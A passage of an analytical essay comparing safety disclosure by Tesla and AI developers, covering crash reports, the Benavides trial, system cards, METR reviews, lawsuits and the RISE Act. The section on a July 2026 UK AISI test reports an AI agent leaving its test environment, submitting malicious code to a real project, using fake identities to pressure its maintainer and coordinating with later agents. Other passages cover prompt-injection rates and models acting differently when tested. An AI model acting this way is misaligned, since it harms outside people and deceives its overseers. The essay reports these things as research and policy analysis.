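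Outsiders had to rely on the number of crashes. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. By Tesla's own figures, an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis seemed to crash four times as often. The comparison is rough because the mileage was an estimate and companies must report scrapes that human drivers often don't report.

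In May 2026 Tesla withdrew its confidentiality claims for all 17 robotaxi crashes up to March. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* summarises each one and concludes that most weren't the system's fault, which is slightly generous. In eight crashes, another road user ran into the Tesla, which was usually standing still, and in a ninth a dog ran into it. In six, the Tesla hit something while driving itself, including a metal chain, a trailer hitch and an electricity pole (one of the six followed a puncture). In the other two, a remote operator took over because the car was stuck, then drove it into a fence in one case and a construction barricade in the other.

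Nobody outside Tesla could have worked out that last detail from the count, and it matters to passengers. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* points out that other companies' remote staff generally advise the car instead of steering it. The rest of the narratives helped Tesla. Its record was mixed and mostly mild, with one injury that led to hospital treatment, but its silence for most of a year let people assume the worst. Buyers in Grossman's model also assume the worst when a seller is silent, but the seller expects this and publishes at once.

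Tesla seems to have kept to the new policy. *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in the online registry The Machine Record, has a copy of a federal report that includes the narrative, which describes a Dallas robotaxi driving over a pothole at 29 mph in September 2026.

### Driver assistance stays redacted

Tesla has not been as open about Autopilot and FSD. It accounts for about 85% of all Level 2 crash reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, and has withheld the narrative on 99.9% of them, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. It also withholds the software version and whether the system was meant to be used on that road. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost nothing. Tesla's large share of the reports doesn't by itself mean its system is worse, because its customers probably drive the most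 miles with driver assistance.

Electrek, an electric-car news site that has become a sharp critic of Tesla, has been identifying the fatal crashes by matching the place, month, vehicle and time in the federal files to local news stories. By mid-October 2026 it had confirmed nine. In Lake Mary, Florida, a Model 3 was stopped in an interstate lane when a truck hit it from behind and killed the driver. State troopers couldn't explain why the car had stopped. Tesla's report listed driver assistance as engaged and the speed as 0 mph. A few weeks later, another Model 3 of the same model year was stopped on a highway in Mesa, Arizona, at three in the morning when a vehicle hit it from behind and killed its driver. Driver assistance was engaged in that crash too.

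A driver who knew about those two crashes might watch for similar ones. The crashes don't prove that the software stopped the cars, since it can be engaged without being at fault. In Texas, a Model 3 crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, and federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator to the floor (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Electrek complains that such details come out when they help Tesla. The narratives would answer many of these questions, in Tesla's favour or against it.

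Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, the most for any month so far. Four were fatal. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described three more deaths in the files, which were still redacted.

### Five seconds or thirty

Tesla does publish its own safety statistics on driver assistance, and its executives have called a car on FSD ten times safer than one driven by a person. In a June 2026 letter that drew on a Reuters investigation, Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

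One complaint concerns which crashes Tesla counts. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds. If FSD drifts towards a barrier and the driver takes over, then skids for eight seconds before crashing, NHTSA counts the crash but Tesla doesn't. If 100 crashes fall within NHTSA's window and only 70 of them within Tesla's, Tesla's published rate is 30% lower than it would be under NHTSA's rule.

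The longer window also counts some crashes unrelated to FSD, such as one where a driver switches it off, drives normally for 25 seconds and then runs a red light. NHTSA counts broadly because it is looking for early signs of defects. A company could publish both figures and let readers judge for themselves.

The senators' other objections are harder to answer. Tesla compared its own crashes in which an airbag went off with crashes nationwide in which a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder accidents. It also compared its fairly new cars with a much older American fleet. Its crash count relies on radio reports from the cars, so it may miss crashes violent enough to destroy the transmitter.

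The federal figures can't correct this, because NHTSA doesn't collect the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) gives a count of eight crashes in the first two months of service of Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. That count would be alarming over 50,000 miles but excellent over 5 million. The senators want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, as California now does for robotaxis.

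### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Drivers using Level 2 systems don't always bear all the responsibility for a crash. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. McGee settled separately. Tesla maintained that he was entirely to blame.

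Within moments of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "snapshot" of what its cameras recorded and what its computer did. When the plaintiffs asked for the snapshot in 2023, Tesla said it couldn't find it. In October 2024, a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered the file from a copy of the car's computer and found confirmation that Tesla had received it on the night of the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a Tesla engineer testified that somebody had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the company's copy.

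The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to penalize Tesla by deciding the case against it, but she refused. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), she found that Tesla, which its lawyer called "clumsy", had been negligent, but she did not find that it had deliberately withheld or destroyed evidence. She ordered Tesla to pay the cost of the search.

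Both sides used the file at trial. It showed that the car had detected the SUV from about 170 feet and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. The plaintiffs said Autopilot should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla said the data proved that an attentive driver could have reacted, and that it would "never think about hiding" data so helpful to its case. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Thadani and Siddiqui quote an unnamed person familiar with Tesla's thinking who believed the dispute over the data had a "significant impact on the verdict".

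Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Business groups also filed in support of Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) objects to a duty to install safety features that aren't standard in the industry, and the Washington Legal Foundation's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct wasn't bad enough to justify punitive damages.

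The case is a warning to any company that thinks missing data will protect it in court. But it reached a jury only because the plaintiffs turned down a confidential settlement that they described as "a lot of money". Tesla had already settled at least four similar cases before trial. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that the company settled another in September 2026. In a separate suit over a death on Autopilot, Electrek reports, a judge sanctioned Tesla for producing about 123,000 pages of "virtually useless" documents four days before a hearing, even though it could easily have produced the relevant ones. One lost file may well be an accident, but a second case makes it harder to believe that the company's habits in general are accidental, though it doesn't change Judge Bloom's finding about the first.

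### Whether the liable company says more

If liability decided how open these companies are, the federal crash narratives would divide neatly between driver assistance and robotaxis. They don't.

| | Publish narratives | Withhold narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance, driver normally liable | GM, Ford, Honda, Toyota | Tesla |
| Robotaxis, company liable | Waymo, Zoox and other operators; Tesla since May 2026 | Tesla until May 2026 |

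A company's name is a better predictor of its openness than who pays for its crashes. Waymo fits the view that liability makes developers candid. On that view, Tesla should also have been candid about its robotaxis, but it withheld everything about them for most of their first year. Tesla stopped doing so in May 2026, and no change in liability law that month explains why.

The *Benavides* verdict allows a rough before-and-after comparison. It must have raised what Tesla expects to pay for driver-assistance crashes, yet Tesla kept redacting its reports of those crashes as before. This counts against the hope that lawsuits make companies more candid, at least within fifteen months and with an appeal pending. It provides little evidence on whether liability makes companies conceal more, because Tesla was already withholding 99.9% of its crash narratives and had almost no room to increase that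 share.

Good results explain more of what these companies disclose than liability does. Waymo had driven over 127 million miles without a human driver, and reported 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 91% fewer with serious injuries. A company with that record would publish it under almost any rule, because it needs to reassure nervous passengers. Tesla also publishes the driver-assistance statistics that make it look good. Its release of the robotaxi narratives fits the same pattern, because the 17 crashes were mostly minor, while the driver-assistance files include many deaths.

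Permits probably also matter. Waymo needs California's approval to carry paying passengers there, and it saw the state suspend Cruise's driverless permits after Cruise gave a misleading account of one crash. Tesla began its robotaxi service in Texas, where California's regulators have no authority. Competition is a less reliable explanation, since both companies have used it to justify secrecy and Waymo has also gained from looking more open than Tesla. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota, whose drivers are normally liable, may publish their narratives because they have few crashes to describe.

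The best evidence that liability affects disclosure is Tesla's behavior since May 2026. It now publishes narratives for the cars whose crashes it has to answer for and withholds them for the cars whose drivers it can blame. But a company that wanted to release 17 mild narratives and withhold nearly 4,000 others, some about fatal crashes, would do the same. Tesla also wrote the files because the federal order required it to, not because of liability. Without that order, nobody outside the company would know that driver assistance was on when the Model 3 stopped on the interstate in Lake Mary.

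## What AI developers publish about their models' failures

Developers of chatbots and coding agents are not subject to any equivalent of the federal crash order. California and the European Union now require some safety documents from the largest developers, but developers still decide most of what they test and how they describe the results.

### From two pages to 186

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, a gap that an overall accuracy figure would have hidden. To expose such gaps, Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and seven co-authors proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) that every model come with a card, a page or two long, that breaks down test results by group. Their sample card, for software that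 detects smiles, showed that it was especially likely to report smiles on older men who weren't smiling. A similar card for the fracture software would list 6 in 100 for children next to 2 in 100 for adults.

The model card format suited models that did one job. In March 2023, OpenAI published a document of about 60 pages on GPT-4, which it called a system card because it described the filters and usage rules around the model as well as the model itself. Leading developers now usually publish a system card with each major model.

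Anthropic has since added risk reports, which argue for an overall conclusion about how dangerous its models are. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions against their developer's intentions, is "very low, but not fully negligible". The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rests on eight claims, including that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities".

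A system card mostly gives failure rates. A risk report comes closer to residual risk because it covers what could still go wrong after monitoring and other safeguards, but Anthropic gives its overall ratings in words. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post about the company's report of that date, the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". Readers can't tell from this how much the risk grew. The post also says the report disclosed that Anthropic had overlooked a gap in one of its misuse classifiers for eleven months.

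### How two system cards describe failure

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) use nearly every way of describing a failure. Both companies have since released stronger models.

Developers publish measured rates for some failures. OpenAI reported that 4.8% of answers from GPT-5's reasoning version contained at least one major factual error. The prompts were typical of what people ask ChatGPT, the model could browse the web, and another AI model graded the answers. Anthropic reported that a single prompt injection attempt succeeded against Claude 4.7% of the time on a test made up of strong attacks. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads.

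Other statements compare the model with an older one. OpenAI also wrote that GPT-5 gave 78% fewer answers with a major error than its predecessor o3. That sounds impressive, but a fall from 22% to 4.8% and a fall from 1% to 0.22% are both 78%, and a business customer would treat them very differently. (OpenAI printed the 22% as well, so readers could tell.)

Developers can also disclose a failure rate by publishing a success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, so it failed almost one in five. Anthropic presented the score as an achievement, which it was at the time.

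OpenAI's caution that its models don't replace a medical professional is a general warning, with no rate attached.

The omissions are harder to see, although OpenAI acknowledged one in the GPT-5 card. It said it did not yet have a reliable benchmark for conversations involving emotional dependence or mental distress, and was working on one. Neither company reported how often its model's errors hurt anyone, so readers could not calculate the residual risk from either card.

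### Why a rate on a test isn't a rate in use

The GPT-5 system card contains two very different error rates for the same model. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult, the reasoning version answered 40% of the questions wrongly without web access. The two tests count errors differently, but most of the gap between the rates comes from the difficulty of SimpleQA's questions and the lack of web access.

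If a model gets 2% of routine questions wrong and 40% of obscure ones, a company where one question in ten is obscure will see an error rate of 5.8%, while one where half are obscure will see 21%. Neither company will find its own rate in the model card, because the developer doesn't know what its customers will ask. The error rate of fracture-reading software also depends on the cases it sees, but a hospital knows how many of its patients are children.

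The rate also depends on the number of attempts. In Anthropic's prompt-injection test, attackers succeeded 33.6% of the time with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an equal 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time, so some scenarios must have resisted repeated attacks while others were easy to attack. Customers would want to know which kind they have, and an average doesn't show this.

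Unlike wrist-fracture software or a fuel tank, a model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August risk report.

### Scoring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by a team based largely at Stanford University, gives companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose, such as the sources of their training data, the risks they tested for and how people use their models. The points measure openness rather than safety, so a company with very poor test results could score well by publishing them.

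The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers 13 companies.

| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
| xAI | 14 |
| Midjourney | 14 |

The average score on the Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41. Part of the fall came from changes to the Index, because the researchers made the criteria harder and added four companies that scored poorly. Without those four, the average would still be only about 49. Scores also depend on effort, since companies that prepared their own reports and worked with the researchers scored considerably higher.

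The three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to businesses. The researchers suggest that the five big developers in the middle (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) have a reason to avoid a low score but little reason to aim for a high one. Differences in liability law can't explain the spread in scores, since most of these companies face the same American courts. Pressure from customers probably explains more of it, since a bank can refuse to sign a contract until a supplier answers its questions.

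### Who should test Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with downloadable weights, so anyone with enough computing power could run and build on it. In the model card, Meta warned that nobody can predict all of the model's outputs and that some may be inaccurate or objectionable. It concluded that "developers should perform safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications". The "developers" here are the businesses that build products on Llama, not Meta, and elsewhere in the card Meta puts them "in the driver seat".

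Leaving product testing to the companies that build on a model is partly sensible. If a small company turns Llama 4 into software that reads X-ray reports, Meta can't test that software without seeing it. But the small company doesn't know everything Meta found in its own tests or exactly what data went into the model, so it can measure how often its product fails but may struggle to find out why.

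The sentence would also help Meta in a lawsuit, because Meta could say that it had told the company to test. Its licence also supplies the model "as is". A law like the AI LEAD Act would mostly spare deployers and let victims sue the developer, so telling others to test would protect Meta much less. Meta would then have more reason to tell builders which tests to run and what it had already found, at least where the builders' precautions could prevent an injury that Meta would have to pay for.

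### What METR read in private

Readers of a system card normally can't check its claims. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has been able to compare some of Anthropic's public claims with private ones.

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the review probably improved the document.

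In October METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

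For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Those examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report therefore gave too favourable a picture of this safeguard, whether or not Anthropic intended that. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers describe their work as fairly lightweight and based only on the report, so they did not inspect the monitoring itself.

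METR had much better access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but it could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

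*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public sentence fairly reported Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty. The omission mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low.

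Anthropic cited competition as the reason for its redactions, as Waymo did when it went to court over its permit application. That reason is believable for research methods, but it would be weaker for withholding examples of poor monitoring, which would help a plaintiff's lawyer more than a competitor.

### The July 2026 test

On July 28, 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed data leaving one of their systems through an anonymity network. AI agents were supposed to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. One of them, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had gone onto the real internet and submitted malicious code to a public software project. It then used accounts under several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found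 no evidence of real-world harm.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* gives the kind of numbers that system cards often lack. Staff reviewed 122 runs of the challenge by seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the Mythos 5 figure at nine runs out of 43, or 21%. This doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would attack strangers in a customer's tasks, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a badly written prompt led the agent to think it couldn't solve the task within the rules, although it also misbehaved in runs where it had the right instructions. The nine runs also weren't independent, because one agent left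 public messages explaining how to reuse its fake accounts, and later agents found the messages and used the accounts.

Anthropic had already disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three tests, after a partner's misconfigured software connected them to the internet. It found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a fourth. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, and might not have found it otherwise. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

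The company's explanation also changed. In a letter to Congress, it described the break-ins as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", blaming mainly the test environment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later backed away from this explanation, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed it could have handled the letter better. By August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), the company was blaming poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

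Anthropic said it had described both faults in earlier system cards. If so, the descriptions didn't make AISI careful enough, even though it is one of the best-informed readers of such documents. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone because it wasn't clear that a model with alignment training needed that instruction. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was slow to reconsider as models improved. A doctor who reads that fracture software "may perform less well on younger patients" could easily take too little care in the same way. AISI might have restricted internet access if it had been told how often the same behaviour occurred in a test with open access.

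The two organisations published further investigations on October 23. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the fake accounts "a severe form of dishonesty". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated replays, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, on grounds that didn't hold up. It frequently attacked even in scenarios where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) adds that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks.

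Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If AISI's doubts are right, a future system card could report a much lower failure rate for a model that would behave no better outside tests.

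Outside testers also publish comparisons that a developer would rather not emphasize. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested it in a full simulation with the filters off. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attempted such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

### Safety documents in court

Plaintiffs' lawyers have to write a complaint before discovery gives them access to a company's files, so the company's public documents are among their best evidence at that stage. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Adam Raine's parents filed in August 2025, cites OpenAI's own test scores. It alleges that GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm test made up of single prompts, but only 73.5% when OpenAI tested it with longer conversations, the method it used for GPT-5. If the allegation is right, the perfect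 score came from a test that didn't resemble how Adam used the chatbot, which he had talked to for months.

That October the family amended the complaint to cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. They allege that the company weakened its rules on conversations about suicide twice, in May 2024 and February 2025. In November, plaintiffs in seven more suits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic. To prove that, they will need internal documents or testimony from a former employee.

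These are all allegations, and OpenAI disputes the Raine family's account. Besides the safety scorecard, its defence relied on general warnings. It pointed out that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and that it told users to check what the chatbot said. Such warnings can help a developer in court even if they give users almost no information about risk. When a complaint quotes a test score, every developer's lawyers have a reason to ask whether the next card needs so many scores.

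OpenAI published more after the Raine family sued it. Its GPT-5 system card, published on August 7, 2025, had no figures on emotional dependence. On August 26, the day of the suit, the company wrote in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. On October 27 it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 92% of over 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, compared with 27% for the version it replaced. OpenAI promised to include tests of this kind in its standard safety testing for new models.

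This is the clearest known case of a developer changing its disclosures after a lawsuit over an AI model, and the change was in the direction optimists about liability would predict. But the lawsuit may not have caused it. OpenAI had already said in the GPT-5 card that it was working on these measurements, and by October it was also under pressure from newspapers, state attorneys general and a Senate hearing where Adam's father testified.

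OpenAI published the 27% figure in the same announcement as the 92%, when it could present the older figure as a problem it had largely solved. Tesla likewise released its robotaxi narratives when they turned out to be mild. Knowing the 27% figure would have helped users of the August version while they were still using it. OpenAI did take some legal risk by publishing the figure, because anyone that version harmed can now quote it.

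### What Anthropic told investors

The S-1 that Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public exposes it directly to legal risk, while system cards do so mostly indirectly. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can recover losses from a company if its S-1 contains an important false statement or leaves out an important fact, even by honest mistake. The 1995 safe harbour, which protects companies' forecasts from some lawsuits, doesn't apply to a company's first public sale of shares. If strict liability for omissions makes companies more specific, the S-1 should describe failures more specifically than a system card does.

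Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. They take up about 94 of roughly 300 pages, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also writes that misaligned models could undermine its own safety research, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. This last warning weakens the case for relying on insurers to reveal failure rates.

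None of these warnings has a number attached. The difference is clearest when several of Anthropic's documents deal with the same subject, misaligned behaviour:

| Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| Assessment of the July test, October 2026 | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off |
| Risk report, August 2026 | The risk is "low", with eight supporting claims and a list of limitations |
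| S-1, October 2026 | Autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |

The documents written for researchers and the public describe known failures more specifically than Anthropic's S-1, which was written under the threat of shareholder suits. The S-1 is blunter in one respect. Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The company makes a similar admission in its risk report, where it accepts that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

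The comparison covers only Anthropic, which has built its reputation on talking about danger. The two kinds of document also have different readers. Investors want to know what could cost Anthropic money, and a failure rate in a hacking test is hard to convert into dollars. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and would like AI companies to write a second prospectus about those.

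In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic played down the danger in the filing to sound like a normal company, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as routine. Anthropic could have done this even in 69,800 words, because securities law gives it a strong reason to mention every hazard but much less reason to say which ones its own staff worry about most.

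## Immunity in exchange for disclosure

In Anthropic's S-1, the threat of lawsuits seems to have produced long warnings rather than failure rates. Some lawmakers would instead protect developers from lawsuits if they publish what they know about the risks. The developer of the fracture software hides the software's failure rate of 6 in 100 on children's wrists partly because a family could use the figure in court. If disclosure gave the developer immunity, the engineer could safely write the figure down, the developer could publish it, and doctors could check children's scans themselves.

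*The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls immunity the "carrot" and ordinary liability the "stick". ARI says the case for immunity holds "in principle". In practice, a lot depends on what the developer must disclose, who checks the disclosure, what protection the developer gets, and how it can lose that protection.

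### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in June 2025. The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. A learned professional holds a licence, owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgment. The emergency doctor reading wrist scans qualifies, but a teenager talking to a chatbot doesn't. A hospital that lets the software clear scans overnight with no doctor looking at them probably doesn't qualify either.

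Senator Cynthia Lummis argues in a press release, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. Under her bill, doctors and lawyers would still have to verify what the software produces and take responsibility for their own advice.

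To qualify, a developer has to provide three documents:

- a public model card covering training data sources, evaluation methods, performance metrics, intended uses, limitations and safeguards against errors
- a public model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden prompts, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to human raters
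- "clear and conspicuous" documentation that tells professionals about known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses

The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety from the specification, and it must give a written reason for each redaction. The bill has no such allowance for the model card. These rules are stricter than the practice of Waymo and Anthropic, which have both cited competition as a reason to withhold safety information. But the specification contains instructions rather than test results, so it would probably be the least useful of the three documents for software that reads X-rays.

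The developer would also have to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a "new and material failure mode". Immunity wouldn't cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and patients could still bring state-law claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. No agency or auditor would review the documents. A judge would first see them after a patient had sued and the developer had claimed immunity. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

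### Whether the card has to state the 2 per cent

The developer would probably have to disclose the software's accuracy in some form, but it would have a lot of choice about how, because the bill requires "performance metrics" without naming any. A doctor would learn the same thing from "98% accurate" as from "wrong on 2 of 100". The developer could instead publish a score for how well the software ranks broken wrists above healthy ones. Researchers often use such scores, but a doctor can't convert one into a number of missed fractures.

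The card also has to be consistent with industry standards and at least as rigorous as the cards of "industry peers", which lets the industry set its own standard. If every rival publishes an error rate, the developer has to publish one too, but if none does, an overall score on a familiar benchmark would probably be enough. It isn't clear whether a developer has to match its best peer or only a typical one.

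The failure rate of 6 in 100 on children reflects a known failure mode, so the developer has to describe the problem to doctors. But it isn't clear that the developer has to give the figure, because "Performance may be lower in younger patients" is also a description.

A developer that never sorted its scans by age has nothing to disclose, because the documentation covers only known limitations and the 30-day clock starts only when the developer discovers something. Suppose a developer suspects that its software performs poorly on children's scans. If it tests and publishes the result, it keeps its immunity but loses some sales. If it tests and hides the result, it keeps the sales but risks its immunity. If it doesn't test, it keeps both, as long as its rivals don't test on children's scans either. Under present law, a family could at least argue that the developer should have known. The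 RISE Act would remove that argument, since a developer that should have known but didn't is usually negligent rather than reckless. The bill would therefore make not testing legally safer for this developer than it is now, which is nearly the opposite of what the bill's supporters want.

### Who pays for the ten injuries

In the hospital example, the software's errors cause ten lasting injuries a year, costing $500,000 in total. A change that halved the error rate would prevent five of them. The next table shows what a developer that hasn't made this change would owe, assuming victims recover all the compensation they are entitled to.

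| Rule | If the change would cost $40 a scan | If the change would cost $10 a scan |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $0 | About $250,000 |
| Strict liability with full compensation | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| RISE Act immunity | $0 | $0 |

When the change is too expensive to be reasonable, the RISE Act gives the developer little protection that it didn't already have under negligence, though it does save the developer the cost of defending itself. The Act makes a bigger difference in the right-hand column, where spending $100,000 a year would prevent $250,000 of harm. Under negligence, the developer would make the change to avoid paying the larger sum. With immunity, it saves the $100,000 and owes nothing, provided that it has published its documents and that skipping the change wasn't reckless.

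The losses go back to the doctors and their patients. If doctors were careless in four of the ten cases, they or their insurers would pay $200,000, and the other six patients would bear $300,000 themselves. Those six patients and their doctors did nothing wrong and had no say in the exchange.

A supporter of the bill could reply that publication also puts pressure on the developer, because a hospital that reads "2 in 100" on one card and "1 in 100" on a rival's will buy from the rival. This argument has some merit where the figures are comparable and the hospital pays for the harm. But the hospital doesn't pay the $300,000 that patients bear, so its purchasing decisions will reflect only part of the risk.

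### What a developer risks by hiding a fault

Suppose the developer discovers the children's problem after release and doesn't update its documents. It loses its immunity if this failure "proximately causes a harm" after the 30 days have run out. The wording leaves open how much immunity it loses, so a court could decide that one such harm ends the immunity for the whole product, or that the developer has to pay only for injuries that an update would have prevented.

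In the scan illustration, a developer that owes no damages gains $2.19 per potential scan by hiding the $50 result instead of publishing details that let doctors prevent two of every ten injuries. If it would lose all its immunity when caught, hiding is unprofitable when the chance of being caught is above about 14%. If it would have to pay only for the preventable injuries, the chance must be above about 69%. (Both figures ignore any effect on what hospitals would pay.) A 14% chance is easy to believe, but 69% isn't, because many injured people never find out that software was involved.

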